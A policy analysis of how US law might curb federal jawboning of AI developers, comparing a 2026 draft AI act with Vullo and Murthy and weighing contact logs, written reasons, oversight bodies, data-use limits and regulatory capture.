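Section 141 of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June discussion draft, addresses informal pressure, or "jawboning", which it defines as an official or unofficial effort by a federal officer, employee or agent to "influence, pressure, coerce, or induce" a person or company to restrict, suppress, promote or alter its lawful expression or content. This can include a threat of regulation, an implied expectation or just a conversation.

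Comparing this definition with the *Vullo* rule shows that it is both wider and narrower.

| Contact | Coercion under *Vullo*? | Jawboning under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal health official tells a developer that its model gives an outdated drug dose | No | Probably |
| The deputy's call about tariffs and overdue repairs | Probably, if a court hears an implied threat | Yes |
| A state regulator threatens a developer's insurer because of the model's politics | Yes | No, because the official isn't federal |

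The definition would not have covered Vullo, who worked for New York. It also refers to the expression or content "of such" person or company. If a model's answers aren't the developer's own expression, as some scholars argue, the definition covers them only if they count as the developer's "content".

Section 141 gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to study how federal agencies deal with companies over what their AI systems produce, and a year to report to Congress, but it doesn't ban any of this conduct. The report would recommend ways for people to sue, rules for recording agencies' contacts with companies, and a possible role for inspectors general. Commerce is a poor choice to run the study because it would have to judge its own conduct, including the June order that took two Anthropic models off the market. The study's definition of an agency leaves out Congress and, under a 1992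 Supreme Court decision, probably the president. The study could therefore miss the post in which Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic.

A stronger version would forbid federal and state officials from using or threatening to use their powers to change lawful expression. Officials could still make ordinary requests, but would have to record them. The health official could then call to correct the drug dose, but the rule would not automatically treat the call as harmless.

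### Narrow powers, public rules and written reasons

A narrow statute stops an official from openly ordering a model to change its politics, but not from using a valid power for a bad reason, as with the fine for the late report. Narrowing one power also does little to restrain officials if they can use a broader one. For example, the Pentagon lost under the statute that requires an adversary but has so far won under the one that covers any person.

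The FRONTIER Act requires public rulemaking for its regulations, so an Under Secretary who wanted safety frameworks to cover political misinformation would have to propose that publicly. But this process does not apply to decisions about a single company or to an official's phone calls to one. The general federal requirement to take public comments also exempts contracts, although a separate law covers some purchasing rules.

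The requirement to give written reasons exposed the flaws in the Pentagon's decision in the California case. The statute required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record listed none that he had considered. His department wrote its justification after he had announced the result. It first said it feared that Anthropic would interfere during an operation, then that Anthropic would tamper with a future update. Requiring written reasons works best against officials who are angry or in a hurry, because a more careful official would have written the memo first and left out the complaints about the press.

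### Judges, legislators and auditors

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, so a Commerce Secretary who suspended a model couldn't win in court just by offering a plausible reading of "imminent". But Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges still tend to defer on facts and national security. Judges can also read a power broadly without deferring to the agency, as Henderson accused her colleagues of doing.

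Courts can also be slow. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March and won temporary protection in California after 17 days, but waited 200 days for the decision in Washington. Courts are even less useful against the deputy's phone call, because nobody outside the company knows there is anything to challenge.

Legislators can demand documents, question officials in public and cut a budget without waiting for someone to sue. The Pentagon notified Congress, as the supply chain statute required, but its letters didn't describe any less intrusive measures. Notices like these achieve little if nobody in Congress asks questions. Congress may ask more of them in January, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how agencies use AI for surveillance. A majority from the president's party may ask fewer. But members of Congress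 can themselves put pressure on AI companies, for example by calling an executive to a hearing because they dislike a model's answers.

Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal departments, can read internal messages without waiting for a lawsuit. They could find the record of the deputy's call, or notice that the office had fined only one of six late developers. But a president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice that the law requires, and a judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head alone. However, it can only publish findings, often a year or more after the events. It would be most useful for comparing penalties across companies, since uneven treatment would not be visible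 in a single case.

### Contact logs, expiry dates and limits on data

A log of contacts between officials and developers would address the problem in *Murthy* most directly. Each entry would record the date, the people involved, what the official asked for, and whether the company changed anything. If both sides had to keep a log, comparing the two would reveal any entry that only one side had left out. Inspectors and courts could see the logs immediately, and the public could see them after perhaps 90 days, with details of security flaws removed.

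A log of officials' contacts with AI companies misses hints, private messages that both sides hide, and changes a company makes because it guesses what the government wants. It could also discourage useful warnings, so an official who has found a dangerous flaw should be able to call the company first and log the call the next day.

Powers over models could have an expiry date, like the preemption in the June draft. Trahan told Hendrix that the draft's date was meant as a "forcing function" for Congress. But an expiry date does nothing about abuse before it arrives, and renewal can become routine. Congress renewed Section 702, a 2008 surveillance law with an expiry date, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with some changes each time.

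Safety reports can contain private conversations, so the law should limit how the government uses them. If a developer sends the regulator 50,000 chats to explain how attackers got around its safeguards, tax or immigration officials might want to search them. The law should forbid such uses and bar courts from accepting the results as evidence. Legal protections can still fail in a crisis. Census answers were confidential by law until Congress suspended the protection during the Second World War. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as the researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found in 2007. It is safer to have developers remove users' identities before they send anything, so that officials never have that information to misuse.

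### When the industry controls the regulator

A regulator can also fail in the opposite way, by doing what the companies want. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company can gain a lot from a favorable rule, while each citizen loses too little to organize against it.

Companies can capture a regulator with gifts. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one oil royalty program had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. In AI, capture is more likely to come from shared assumptions and the hope of a better job. Research on officials who leave for private employers is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps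 to show their skills. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An AI regulator's staff would probably be more like the examiners, because only a few companies could offer them much higher pay.

Capture and political control can also occur together. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Huang resigned over a scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A company that relies on a president's favor has good reason to do what he asks, and officials close to the company may be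 slow to enforce the law against it.

### When the cure for one makes the other worse

The usual remedy for regulatory capture is to give elected politicians more control over the regulator, since voters can punish politicians who favor an industry. But that control also lets a president target a company whose models he dislikes. Politicians should therefore set the general standards and the budget, and have no part in decisions about individual companies. A minister could comment on such a case in a public letter.

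Confidential reports keep dangerous details from attackers, but they also make it harder to notice a lenient deal or a political threat. Publishing everything would expose such deals and threats, but it would also give politicians more material to use against a company or an unpopular official. A reasonable compromise is to publish every decision, with its reasons and any penalty, and keep only the technical evidence secret. An inspector outside the regulator should be able to read the whole file.

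Staff hired from AI laboratories may sympathize with their old employers, and some will hope to return. But without them, the regulator has to believe what the companies tell it and can't tell its political superiors when the technical excuse for an order makes no sense. Recruiting from the intelligence agencies would reduce the industry's influence, but would bring in people whose former employers want access to models and data.

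Excluding laboratory staff altogether would be a mistake. New recruits should sell their shares in AI companies, stay away from cases involving a former employer for two years, and wait a year before joining a company they have overseen. Higher pay would make those conditions easier to accept. The regulator should also assign people from different backgrounds to each case, so that a former Anthropic engineer, for example, works with an academic and a career investigator. These rules could still leave a small office with nobody qualified to examine a particular company. Borrowing experts from Britain's institute would then help, since their careers depend less on the company or the president.
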